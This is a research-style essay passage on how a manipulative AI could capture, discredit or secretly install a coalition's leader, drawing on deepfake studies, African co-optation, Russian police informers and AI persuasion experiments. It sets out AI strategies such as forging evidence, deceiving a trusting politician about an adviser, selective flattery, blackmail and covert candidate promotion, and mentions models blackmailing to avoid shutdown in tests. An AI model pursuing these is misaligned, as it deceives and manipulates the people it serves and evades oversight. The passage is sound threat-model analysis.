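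People other than the leader can also cast doubt on a real recording. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed people an authentic political speech about European climate policy, then a bogus fact-check that called it either inaccurate or a deepfake. Both accusations made the speech less credible for at least three days, though people's views on the policy didn't change. Participants found the accusation of inaccuracy easier to believe. An AI protecting a leader it had won over might therefore do better to have a fake fact-checker claim that a real recording contains errors than to call it a forgery.

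### Genuine recordings that politicians denied

In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that AI had made a leaked recording of him and two others discussing Sudan's 2018 revolution and some of the country's leading politicians. Investigations showed that the recording was authentic, according to Mohamed (2026) in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*. Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's statement and found that 91 per cent expressed distrust of it and only 2 per cent expressed belief. Many commenters pointed to the overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang, which they thought no AI could imitate. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but is much weaker now.

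Expert analysis doesn't always end a dispute over a recording. Schiff and colleagues note that Jim Fouts, an American mayor, dismissed tapes of him insulting women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes" even though experts had confirmed them. He won another term in 2019. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, discusses Palanivel Thiagarajan, who was an Indian state's finance minister when he blamed AI for two embarrassing audio clips. Independent experts judged one clip genuine but couldn't settle whether the other was, so he could keep pointing to that one.

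Courts have an advantage here because they can require the speaker to answer questions. When Tesla's lawyers suggested that recorded remarks by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, a California judge provisionally ordered him to testify about them under oath. But a false claim of fakery can be useful even if it convinces no one. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof before the International Criminal Court* (2026) warns that such claims may delay a trial, force both sides into costly disputes between experts and give the accused a ready-made public denial.

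### Each partner can believe a different version

A coalition has to agree on what a recording means before it can act on it, and easy forgery makes this harder even among reasonable people. Suppose one member country thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the leader has made a deal with the AI, and another thinks there is a 50 per cent chance. If forgery is as hard as in the first column of the table, a recording raises these estimates to 72 and 98 per cent, and both countries will probably want to remove her. If forgery is easy, the estimates rise only to about 10 and 67 per cent. The first country then wants to keep her and the second wants to remove her, though both have seen the same recording and reasoned correctly about it.

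Loyalty can widen the gap further. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments in 2020 with 5,724 Americans. People were more likely to doubt a scandal when it reflected badly on their own party, whatever the supporting evidence. A forgery can also lead supporters to excuse something their leader never did. Mohamed found this in comments on a forged recording from March 2024, in which Sudan's army chief seemed to order troops into civilians' homes. Some of the army chief's supporters accepted the recording as real and defended the order.

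Exposing a forgery may not fully clear an honest leader either. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* reports three experiments, with 175 to 275 people each, in which forged video confessions still influenced viewers despite a warning. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested 2,085 people and found that fake scandal videos substantially harmed politicians' reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Journalists' fact-checks reduced that harm. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes another study in which fact-checks did not fully undo the harm.

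Opponents can also dismiss genuine proof of a leader's health. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, fell ill in 2018, and his government released a video to show that he was recovering. According to Schiff and colleagues, claims that the video was a deepfake helped set off a failed coup in January 2019. Bongo later appeared in public, which countered the rumour that he was dead or incapacitated.

### Detection software

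A detector could restore some of a recording's value as evidence. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of forgeries and wrongly flags 10 per cent of genuine recordings. When forgery is cheap, the example has 100 genuine recordings and 200 forged ones. The detector would pass 90 of the genuine recordings and 40 of the forged ones, so guilt would be 69 per cent likely given a recording that passed, compared with 33 per cent without the detector.

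However, an AI could run its forgeries through the same detector and release only those that passed. If it released 200 of these, the figure would fall back to 31 per cent. The coalition could keep its detector secret, but partners who already suspect one another may not accept results from software they can't inspect.

Current detectors are also less accurate on real disputes than in the laboratory. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test set drawn from social media and other real-world sources, freely available detectors did far worse than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts. Detectors may do even worse on forgeries from newer generators, since they tend to be less accurate on kinds of forgery they were not trained on.

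### Why a missing provenance record proves little

A provenance record is signed data showing where a media file came from and how it was changed. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program that follows it attaches a record to the file, so anyone can check whether the file has changed since. Leica sold the first camera with this feature in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have added these records to photographs since 2025. But many devices still don't sign what they record, and many websites and messaging apps remove the records from uploaded files.

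Both genuine and forged recordings would therefore still usually lack a provenance record. If 2 per cent of the genuine recordings in the example carried one, 98 genuine and 200 forged recordings would lack it. A recording without one would still make guilt about 33 per cent likely.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the liar's dividend as the chance that an unsigned recording is fake after it has passed a detector. Once most genuine recordings are signed, a missing signature suggests a fake, so people can more easily deny the genuine recordings that are still unsigned. In the example, if 90 per cent of genuine recordings were signed, an unsigned one would make guilt only about 5 per cent likely.

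If people came to distrust recordings that lack a digital signature, it would be harder to expose a captured leader, meaning one whom the AI has won over. An aide who secretly records her may have only an old phone that can't sign the file, or may remove the file's metadata for fear that it will identify them. Wider signing would help with public events that many people film openly, but it could make a lone whistleblower harder to believe.

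A valid record can mislead too. It may show that a particular camera made a file, but the camera could have been pointed at a screen playing a forgery. In 2025 Nikon revoked its signing certificates after a user got one of its cameras to sign an image that hadn't come from that camera.

### Signed announcements and compulsory labels

Leaders can also sign their own statements cryptographically. If a coalition's members agreed to treat an order or resignation as real only when it carried the leader's signature, a fake broadcast of her resignation would fool far fewer of them. Most politicians instead rely on verified social media accounts, which don't help someone who receives a copied clip.

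Digital signatures can also make a true document harder to deny. In 2016 Democrats suggested that someone might have doctored emails stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. Mail servers had automatically signed many of the messages, so outsiders could confirm that nobody had altered those. But a leader's secret conversation wouldn't pass through an official channel, so the lack of a signature wouldn't show whether a recording of it was real. A captured leader could also sign whatever the AI told her to.

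The European Union instead requires labels on AI-made content under Article 50 of its AI Act. Companies must make their AI generators mark output in a form that software can read. People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it, with lighter duties for obvious art and satire. The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026, though the European Commission later proposed extra time for generators already on the market.

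A manipulative AI could ignore these duties, and they might even help a guilty leader. She could have someone run a genuine recording through an AI editing tool, circulate the copy that carries an AI label, and point to the label as proof that the recording was forged.

### A panel that rules quickly

Technical tests can fail to settle whether a recording is real, so a coalition might also want people with the authority to decide. The World Economic Forum (2024) describes a limited version of this, India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit. The public can send it suspicious audio and video through WhatsApp, and it checks whether AI made them. It can advise voters, but nobody has to act on its findings.

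A coalition's panel would need more power than that. Members could appoint it before any scandal, include experts from rival countries and promise to act on whatever it finds. They could then coordinate around its ruling. Besides the file, the panel could examine the phone that made the recording and question everyone who was in the room. It would have to avoid software that the AI could have tampered with, and perhaps finish within hours if a summit was about to start.

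Sometimes the panel won't know whether a recording is real, as with one of the two Indian clips. If forgery is as easy as in the example, removing every leader who faces a recording would remove two innocent leaders for each guilty one, while ignoring recordings would leave all the guilty ones in place. Members could agree in advance on a smaller step for unsettled cases, such as requiring a deputy to countersign the leader's decisions until the panel finishes its work. This would harm an innocent leader much less than dismissal and would stop a guilty one from acting alone.

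## How could an AI win over or come to steer a leader?

A leader whom people still trust may be more useful to a manipulative AI than one it has discredited, because people will follow her lead. The AI could reward her, make itself indispensable as an adviser, flatter her or blackmail her. The evidence on rewards comes from African politics. There is less evidence on the other methods, only a few studies of current AI systems and some arguments about more capable ones.

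### How presidents win over their opponents

Co-optation means winning over an opponent with office, money, service or other benefits. Presidents often do it by appointing opponents as ministers. *Democratic Subversion* (Arriola, DeVaro and Meng, 2021) studied presidential elections in 35 African countries between 1990 and 2016 and found that 62 per cent of incumbents had put at least one opposition politician in the cabinet in the years before an election. Those appointments were associated with nearly two more candidates at the next election, where the average field was about nine.

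The extra candidates may matter more to the president than the new minister's own voters. When a president appoints one opponent, the others learn that a ministry is available, so each has a reason to run alone, show how many votes he commands and bargain afterwards. Cameroon's president, Paul Biya, won only 40 per cent of the vote in 1992 and then appointed eight opposition members. He kept making such appointments, and the number of opposition candidates rose from five in 1992 to 22 in 2011. Presidents may also find it easier to recruit from an opposition that is already splitting, though the result held when Arriola and colleagues controlled for party strength.

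When a president co-opts opponents, his own party resents losing the posts, and a new minister may use the office against him. Abdoulaye Wade served in the cabinet of Senegal's president, Abdou Diouf, and then defeated him in 2000. *Opposition Parties and Authoritarian Control*, a study of 20 African non-democracies, finds that parties with a strong organisation and established secondary leaders resisted co-optation more often. A party leader who depends on activists may lose her position if she accepts a post. In Uganda, according to African Arguments' *Uganda*, President Yoweri Museveni looks for frustrated opposition leaders whose careers are in trouble. An AI with access to politicians' messages could find such people quickly, and it would have no party of its own to resent the appointments.

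### Odinga's agreements

Raila Odinga joined Moi's cabinet in 2001. His party's monthly donations to community fundraising rallies then rose by 80 per cent, to over $5,500, Arriola and colleagues report. Moi's party gained little lasting benefit from the appointment, since Odinga led the revolt against Moi the next year.

Odinga's agreement with President Uhuru Kenyatta did more damage to his own side. Odinga had boycotted a repeat of the 2017 election and had himself sworn in as the "people's president". On 9 March 2018 the two men shook hands outside Kenyatta's office and announced that they would work together. The Institute for Security Studies' *Raila Odinga makes another dubious deal* lists Kenyatta's gains as recognition as the legitimate president, an end to a campaign of civil disobedience and a divided opposition. Odinga got a joint office with advisers. He told supporters that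 Kenyatta would compensate victims of electoral violence and drop charges against some opposition members.

Odinga had kept the talks secret from his main partners, Kalonzo Musyoka, Musalia Mudavadi and Moses Wetang'ula, according to The Star (2018). Six days after the handshake, his party, the Orange Democratic Movement (ODM), removed Wetang'ula as minority leader in the Senate. Many opposition supporters felt betrayed, The Conversation reported. Some observers thought Odinga had made a deal first because he suspected his partners of planning their own. If they were right, an AI might not need to offer a leader much, because it could hint to each member of a coalition that the others were already negotiating.

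Kenyatta backed Odinga for president in 2022, but Mudavadi and Wetang'ula campaigned for William Ruto, who narrowly won. Two years later, protests against tax increases shook Ruto's government, and senior ODM politicians joined his cabinet. They took the treasury, energy, mining and cooperatives ministries, according to The Star's *How divisions in ODM could puncture pact with Ruto in ‘27 polls* (2025). Odinga and Ruto signed a cooperation agreement in March 2025. Ruto said at the time that the agreement was not about sharing power or the 2027 election, according to Radio Generation's *ODM sets sights on 2027 as Oburu defends Ruto alliance*.

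Odinga died that October, and his party divided over what he had wanted. One faction said his last wish was for ODM to run its own candidate. *ODM split* (Nyarangi, 2026) reports that the other, led by his brother Oburu Oginga, said he had left them in partnership with Ruto. In February 2026, the party dismissed Edwin Sifuna, the secretary-general who spoke for the first faction. The Standard's *Bitter-sweet Orange* traces the trouble to the cabinet appointments, after which the party, which had kept the government in check, quickly went quiet.

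By August 2026 Oginga had dropped the plan for an ODM candidate and was predicting a landslide for Ruto, according to KBC's *Oburu says Ruto will win 2027 election by a landslide*. In November, ODM officials were still demanding a formal power-sharing agreement. "Nothing is for free," one said in allAfrica's *Oburu Odinga Meets Ruto At State House Amid Looming Political Realignment* (2026). Giving up a rival candidacy before settling the terms can't have helped ODM's bargaining position.

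Oginga defends the partnership as good for stability and says the two parties agree on housing and health care. He may well believe it. A leader who took an AI's help with her country's hospitals could be just as sincere, and her partners might find it harder to condemn her for taking that help than for taking a bribe.

### Could an AI make a believable promise?

A politician can trust a president's offer partly because there will be another election. Arriola and colleagues point out that opponents whom a president has cheated could unite against him next time. An AI that expected to win permanently would have no such reason to keep its word.

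Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI gains three points a year from a leader's cooperation and loses one by rewarding her. Each year she cooperates first, and then the AI decides whether to reward her. If it doesn't, it saves one point and she never helps it again. If *p* is the chance that it will still need her the following year, keeping her is worth 2*p* + 2*p*² + …, or 2*p*/(1 − *p*). The AI should reward her as long as *p* is above one-third. As it grows stronger, *p* falls, and at some point it stops rewarding her. She can't use its years of reliable rewards to predict what it will do then.

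She might accept anyway if the AI paid in advance, as Kibaki's backers did for endorsements, or if she thought the coalition would lose. She would know she was receiving a benefit but might not know who was behind it, because the AI could pay through a company or foundation.

Secret payments would tempt only the leaders who were offered them. But if the AI openly gave cheap energy or new medicines to countries that left it alone, every government in the coalition could see what a separate deal was worth, much as Cameroon's politicians could.

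### The adviser who is nearly always right

An AI could win over a leader by being useful, without making any promises. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, imagines a politician who once dismissed an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill and learned to listen to the AI after her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

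Later the AI tells her that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining her. Over the next month, other evidence seems to confirm it. Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think-tank report finds that his foreign policy advice has been consistently poor. Constituents send a flood of emails about an issue he told her to ignore. But the AI fabricated the report and wrote or amplified the emails, and when she asks it to argue in his defence, it gives her the weakest arguments available. She has no particular reason to check this claim more carefully than the many surprising ones that turned out to be true.

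How much the AI's record should count depends on whether she suspects it has a motive to deceive her. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the adviser is disloyal, and that the AI would report a disloyal adviser 90 per cent of the time and wrongly accuse a loyal one 2 per cent of the time. Its accusation should then raise her estimate to 70 per cent. If she also thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI wants him gone and would accuse him whatever the truth, the same accusation should raise her estimate only to 29 per cent. Good advice about bridges doesn't rule out such a motive, because an AI planning to deceive her would give it too.

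The essay answers three objections. One is that governments adopt new technology too slowly for this to happen. It replies that officials already use AI. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that xAI's Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. While a candidate to lead Canada's New Democratic Party was campaigning against job losses from AI, he or possibly his staff used ChatGPT to answer voters' questions online.

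Serving politicians have also consulted AI. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French system Le Chat for a second opinion. Earlier that year New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, who had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. These cases support the reply on adoption, but neither man seems to have let the AI make an important decision for him.

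According to the essay, most of a politician's reasons will favour believing the AI, which weakens another objection, that people are stubborn about things they have reason not to believe. The AI has been right before, her colleagues trust it, and it can present a claim to suit her existing views. Rivals who follow its advice may also get ahead of her if she stops to question everything.

The third objection is that the truth will come out. The essay replies that tobacco executives claimed for years that smoking was safe, although others kept correcting them. An AI that sorts and summarises a politician's reading could also leave out the correction. If the wronged adviser got into her office, she might treat his protest as one argument against many.

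### Would anybody expose the lie?

The essay is a thought experiment about AI systems that outperform people at every remote job and are trying hard to deceive them. A commenter doubts that weaker systems would have so much influence, because human technical advisers also have biases and exaggerate the threats in their own fields, and democracies have survived politicians sometimes trusting them too much. The author replies that an AI would advise many officials at once and control much of what they read, whereas a human adviser's boss still does most of the important thinking. Their views end up fairly close, since the commenter accepts that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to a much more capable AI, but would call that a problem of competence rather than persuasion.

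A case from England gives some support to each side. Another commenter describes how police barred an Israeli team's fans from a football match, partly because of an earlier visit that an AI had invented. The AI's invention was an error rather than a plot, and the people who should have checked it missed it. But outsiders discovered it, and the local police chief left his post.

Rival AI systems might expose a deliberate lie, but only if a rival could detect it and was disposed to reveal it. A second system that read the forged think-tank report could repeat its claims. If the two systems disagreed, the politician might dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary mistake, trust whichever system she liked better, or lose faith in both. The essay therefore argues that competition probably would not make her immune to manipulation.

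That may be too pessimistic about this particular lie. The rival would only have to worry her enough that she asked her chief of staff where the story of the absences came from, or spoke to the adviser herself. She has known him for years and has evidence about his character that never passed through a computer. A false forecast of what a foreign government will do is much harder for her to check, and a coalition's leader would depend on many such forecasts. Partners who used AI systems from different companies could compare forecasts, if they were willing to share them.

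### Advisers that serve someone else

An AI adviser might also deceive its user on another person's behalf. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, calls this a secret loyalty. The system appears to serve the institution that uses it while advancing someone else's interests. Forethought thinks the heads of AI companies are most likely to create one, though officials and foreign governments might also try. An executive whose AI systems did most of the company's research could order them to build the loyalty into the next model. That model could pass it on to its successor, and few people would be around to notice.

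Forethought is mainly worried about armies that rely on AI, but also notes that an AI system could give its master's opponents misleading strategic advice or deliberately do worse work for them. To mislead the leader of a coalition, the system could rate a partner as slightly less reliable than it was, or list her best option third out of five. Each judgement would look reasonable on its own, and she might never receive a false statement.

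In April 2025 Forethought thought it was very difficult to hide a loyalty in a prominent model. Researchers had trained models to deceive, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and the training took a lot of technical work. Both obstacles shrink as AI systems do more of that work. Forethought recommends audits and buying from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised system can't steer everything.

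The executive could be wrong about whom the system serves. Forethought warns that someone might stage a coup using AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and then lose power to those systems.

### Dependence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI scheming to take it. Governments compete, and one that insists on human officials may fall behind one that automates, so each has a reason to hand a little more over to AI. Politicians would still formally decide, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Anyone reviewing the answers might need another AI to understand them.

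A leader could reach AI dependence this way, relying on the system so heavily that she can no longer decide well without it or check its advice. She might want to switch it off but find that her ministries couldn't function without it. Slow change gives people time to notice and object, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the pressures reinforce one another, since companies that profit from AI will also use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

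This is a forecast, and no study has measured it in politicians. The nearest evidence comes from other jobs. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found growths in 28 per cent of patients before it was introduced and 22 per cent afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the AI may not be the cause. In a 2025 survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University researchers, 319 people who used AI at work described how they checked it. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking.

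Politicians already rely on others to draft laws and speeches, so they may have fewer skills of this kind to lose than doctors do. Their staff have more of these skills to lose, and a leader whose staff could no longer do the work without AI would be just as dependent on it.

### Flattery

AI developers use the term "sycophancy" for a system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It can arise unintentionally. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and explained that the company had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions.

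Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants in a dispute became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship after receiving flattering answers. They also trusted the flattering system more and were more willing to use it again.

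The disputes were personal, but a coalition's leader often has to make peace with offended partners. If two leaders quarrelled and consulted the same system, it might tell each of them that they were right. Neither would think of this as manipulation, because neither would know that the system had also agreed with the other.

A manipulative AI that used flattery to steer a leader would have to praise her selectively, since praising everything she did wouldn't push her in any particular direction. It might admire her firmness whenever she refused a compromise and raise practical doubts whenever she considered one. Her staff may flatter her too, so the AI's flattery might not stand out. The best protection is probably someone who can tell her she is wrong without losing their job.

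### Blackmail

An AI that could read a leader's messages or medical records might threaten to publish what it found. In laboratory tests, AI models have blackmailed fictional executives to avoid being shut down, but researchers had designed those scenarios to leave the models few other options. Blackmail is the only one of the four routes in which the leader is certain to know that somebody is trying to control her, although she may not know it is an AI. She can therefore report the threat, which makes blackmail risky for an AI trying to stay hidden.

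The threat also has a weakness, because the AI loses its hold on the leader once it publishes her secret, and her successor may be harder to control. It might publish anyway to frighten other leaders, but that works only if they learn why she lost power. If recordings are easy to forge, she could more easily deny a genuine one, but the AI could also use fake ones to threaten leaders who have done nothing wrong.

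A leader who gives in to an AI's blackmail can't be sure the demands will end, because the AI can keep a copy of the evidence and come back with another. Whatever she does for the AI also becomes a new secret, usually a worse one. News of an affair might have embarrassed her, but news that she secretly delayed a vote on the AI's behalf could end her career. A coalition could make it easier to confess early by promising that a leader who reports blackmail at once won't lose her post over a purely private matter.

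## How could an AI secretly help its preferred leader rise?

An AI could try to influence which leader the coalition chooses, rather than wait and try to win over whoever is chosen. Hidden sponsorship is secret help that raises the sponsor's preferred leader above rivals, with or without that leader's knowledge. The evidence comes from secret police forces with agents at the top of opposition groups, a wartime attempt to pick a leader for the French, experiments with chatbots and one disputed election. No known case involves an AI sponsoring a politician for its own purposes.

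### Why help someone lead the other side?

With its own candidate in charge, an AI could steer the coalition's decisions and learn its plans early. It would also have kept a stronger rival out of the post, which might be worth the effort even if the AI had no contact with the winner. The AI could also reveal its help later, when doing so would cause the most damage, so that members wondered which of their leader's decisions had been her own.

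The leader need not know about any of this. An AI could show a minor politician's speeches to people likely to enjoy them, point donors towards her, pay for endorsements as Kibaki's backers did, and describe her rivals a little less kindly when people asked about them. She would think she was succeeding on her own, so questioning her wouldn't expose the AI's help.

The AI might even prefer an honest leader who is bad at the job. Suppose a coalition has a 60 per cent chance of success under its best candidate, 30 per cent under an honest but weak one and 10 per cent under an agent who follows the AI's orders. If the members have an even chance of exposing the agent in time and replacing him with the best candidate, their overall chance under the agent is 35 per cent. The AI then does better with the weak leader, who has no secret for the members to expose. But exposure might leave members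 so suspicious of one another that even the best candidate would have only a 20 per cent chance. The coalition's overall chance under the agent would then be 15 per cent, and the AI would do better with him. The AI's choice therefore depends a lot on how well movements recover when they learn that one of their leaders worked for the enemy.

### Azef and Malinovsky

Yevno Azef was a student in Germany in 1893 when he offered to inform on other Russian students for money. The Okhrana, the Tsar's secret police, hired him. He helped found the Socialist Revolutionary Party and became deputy to Grigory Gershuni, who ran its assassination branch, the Combat Organisation. Gershuni named Azef his successor, and Azef took over when the police arrested Gershuni in 1903.

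Azef gave the police a long list of his comrades, including 17 of his own subordinates in 1905 alone. He also organised the murders of Vyacheslav Plehve, the interior minister and nominally his employer, in 1904 and of the Tsar's uncle in 1905. The killings made the party trust Azef so much that he could hand his party rivals to the police without arousing suspicion. The police got their information, but they had little control over what he did to keep his followers' confidence.

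The party was slow to believe that Azef was an informer. An Okhrana officer anonymously warned it about both Azef and another informer, Tatarov. Revolutionaries killed Tatarov in April 1906 but left Azef alone. Vladimir Burtsev, the magazine editor who finally exposed Azef, belonged to none of the revolutionary committees, according to Kronenhitter's *The Sherlock Holmes of the Revolution*. A sympathetic police officer helped Burtsev, and Alexei Lopukhin, a former police director, confirmed his suspicion. Three veteran revolutionaries spent a month hearing the evidence. In January 1909 the party ordered Azef's death, but he escaped to Germany.

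*The Exposure of Azef, a Modern 'Judas'* argues that the revolutionaries probably coerced Lopukhin, though they claimed he had helped out of love of truth. It also concludes that the Socialist Revolutionary Party never fully recovered from the shock. That may be true of its morale and its terrorist campaign, but the party still won more votes than any other in the Constituent Assembly election of November 1917.

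Roman Malinovsky was a metalworker and trade unionist. The police arrested him five times and each time arranged his release in a way that looked innocent. From 1910 they paid him a salary and told him to stop the factions of the Russian Social Democratic Labour Party from reuniting. He joined the Bolsheviks, the faction led by Vladimir Lenin, who wanted a complete break with the rival Mensheviks. Malinovsky impressed Lenin, and in 1912 Malinovsky joined the Bolsheviks' Central Committee and won a seat in parliament. The police were now paying him 8,000 roubles a year, more than their director earned. He helped them arrest Joseph Stalin and Yakov Sverdlov, and by mid-1913 he was the only Bolshevik leader not in exile.

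Lenin also benefited from the police's work, apparently without knowing it. The police sabotaged Social Democrats who wanted to reconcile the factions and who were also Lenin's opponents. He took no orders from the police, but his own views happened to suit them. They misjudged him badly, since his party seized power in 1917. An AI could make the same mistake if it backed a leader because it expected her to fail.

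The Menshevik leader Julius Martov called Malinovsky a spy in January 1913, and Lenin refused to believe it. In May 1914 a deputy interior minister who feared a scandal made Malinovsky resign his seat and leave the country. A Bolshevik commission then cleared him, although two party members testified that they suspected him. After the Tsar fell, an official inquiry established that he had been an agent. Lenin (1917) complained in *Prosecute Rodzyanko and Junkovsky for Concealing an Agent Provocateur!* that the deputy minister and a leading parliamentarian had both known this by 7 May 1914 and had warned nobody. Malinovsky returned to Russia in 1918, and the Bolsheviks tried him and shot him the same day.

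Lenin wrote in *"Left-Wing" Communism* (1920) that Malinovsky's betrayals had sent "scores and scores" of comrades to penal servitude and hastened the death of many. But to gain the party's confidence, Malinovsky also had to help it set up legal newspapers, which Lenin thought had educated tens of thousands of new Bolsheviks. Lenin had defended Malinovsky for years, so he had a motive for finding something good in the affair. Still, Azef's assassinations also suggest that an agent who never helps his movement will not rise far in it.

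### Two informers in East Germany

New parties formed within weeks in East Germany in the autumn of 1989, and they needed leaders quickly. Wolfgang Schnur, a lawyer well known for defending dissidents and church members, became leader of Democratic Awakening. Ibrahim Böhme, a human rights activist, helped found a new Social Democratic Party and became its chairman early in 1990. Both had informed for the Stasi for many years. A court later convicted Schnur of betraying two of his clients, the singer Stephan Krawczyk and the director Freya Klier. Böhme had reported on friends, including the writer Reiner Kunze.

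Schnur resigned four days before the country's first free election, on 18 March 1990, after his past came out. Democratic Awakening got 0.9 per cent of the vote, but its larger ally, the Christian Democratic Union, won and took it into government. Böhme's Social Democrats came second. The West German magazine *Der Spiegel* exposed him the week after the election. He denied the report but gave up the chairmanship, and his party joined the government without him.

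The Stasi probably did not plan either man's rise to party leadership. The government was already dissolving the Stasi by January 1990, so nobody was left to give the two men orders when they campaigned. They had spent years at the centre of small opposition circles because the Stasi wanted informers there, and people from those circles went on to found the new parties. Similarly, an AI that had helped many young activists in small ways might find, years later, that one of them was a serious candidate.

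All four men's movements survived, and three of the four soon reached government. That counts against the more pessimistic version of the example, in which exposure ruins even the best replacement. Democratic Awakening suffered most at the polls, though it was small and might have done badly under any leader. But these were mostly single parties, which tend to survive such shocks better than coalitions. Rival governments might also suspect one another of having known.

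### The general whom Washington preferred

Powerful backing doesn't always secure the leadership. President Roosevelt distrusted Charles de Gaulle, who led the Free French from London. When American and British troops landed in French North Africa in November 1942, the Americans brought in General Henri Giraud, who had escaped from a German prison that April. They expected the French forces there to obey him, but the forces ignored him. The Allies had to make a deal with Admiral François Darlan, a senior figure in the collaborationist Vichy regime. Giraud took over in North Africa only after an assassin killed Darlan on 24 December.

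Giraud then had many more soldiers than de Gaulle, and the United States was equipping them. In June 1943 the two generals became joint presidents of the French Committee of National Liberation. By November de Gaulle was running it alone, and in April 1944 Giraud lost his military command. The Resistance inside France had declared its support for de Gaulle. Giraud had little interest in politics and had hurt his own cause by initially keeping some of Vichy's officials and laws.

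The United States supported Giraud openly, so his critics could call him Washington's man. Secret help from an AI would avoid this. De Gaulle also had a sponsor, since Britain paid for his movement despite his quarrels with Churchill. Giraud's failure therefore shows that a great deal of sponsorship couldn't make up for a lack of followers and political skill, but not that sponsorship is useless. An AI that deliberately chose a weak leader like Giraud would also have to keep protecting him if it wanted him to stay in place, because abler colleagues could easily push him aside.

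### Can chatbots sell a candidate?

The Okhrana needed years to help an agent rise, and it could do so only by recruiting people. An AI that talks to millions of people could promote a candidate through those conversations alone.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), tested whether a conversation with an AI could sway voters during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to a short conversation with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Among some 2,300 Americans, the AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. Roughly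 a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

These experiments are the closest to a leadership contest, since they concern named politicians in real campaigns. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the help wasn't hidden. People might be less guarded with an assistant they thought was neutral, but they might also pay it less attention than volunteers in a study do, and they would hear from the other side's campaign.

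The number of voters an AI talks to matters as much as how persuasive it is. Suppose a candidate is losing a two-way race by 48 to 52, and an AI would change the vote of one in 20 people it talks to. She needs just over 2 per cent of all voters to switch to her, so the AI would have to talk to more than 40 per cent of them.

### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows how far each type of persuader moved people compared with a neutral chat.

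| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters had chosen the proposals, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI.

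Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted well how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. An AI promoting a candidate could therefore persuade people by supplying many plausible details about her record, though more claims also give her rivals more to check.

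In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was either group's effect on donations. This fading matters less in a leadership contest than in most politics, because a sponsor has to win only once and can concentrate its persuasion in the last few days.

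The experiment is otherwise further from a leadership contest than Lin and colleagues' work. It tested opinions on policies rather than people, and the persuaders were strangers to their audience. A few dozen politicians who have known the candidates for years often choose a coalition's leader. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage may not hold against someone the audience already trusts. A public primary like Hungary's in 2021 would probably be easier to influence.

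### The party nobody mentions

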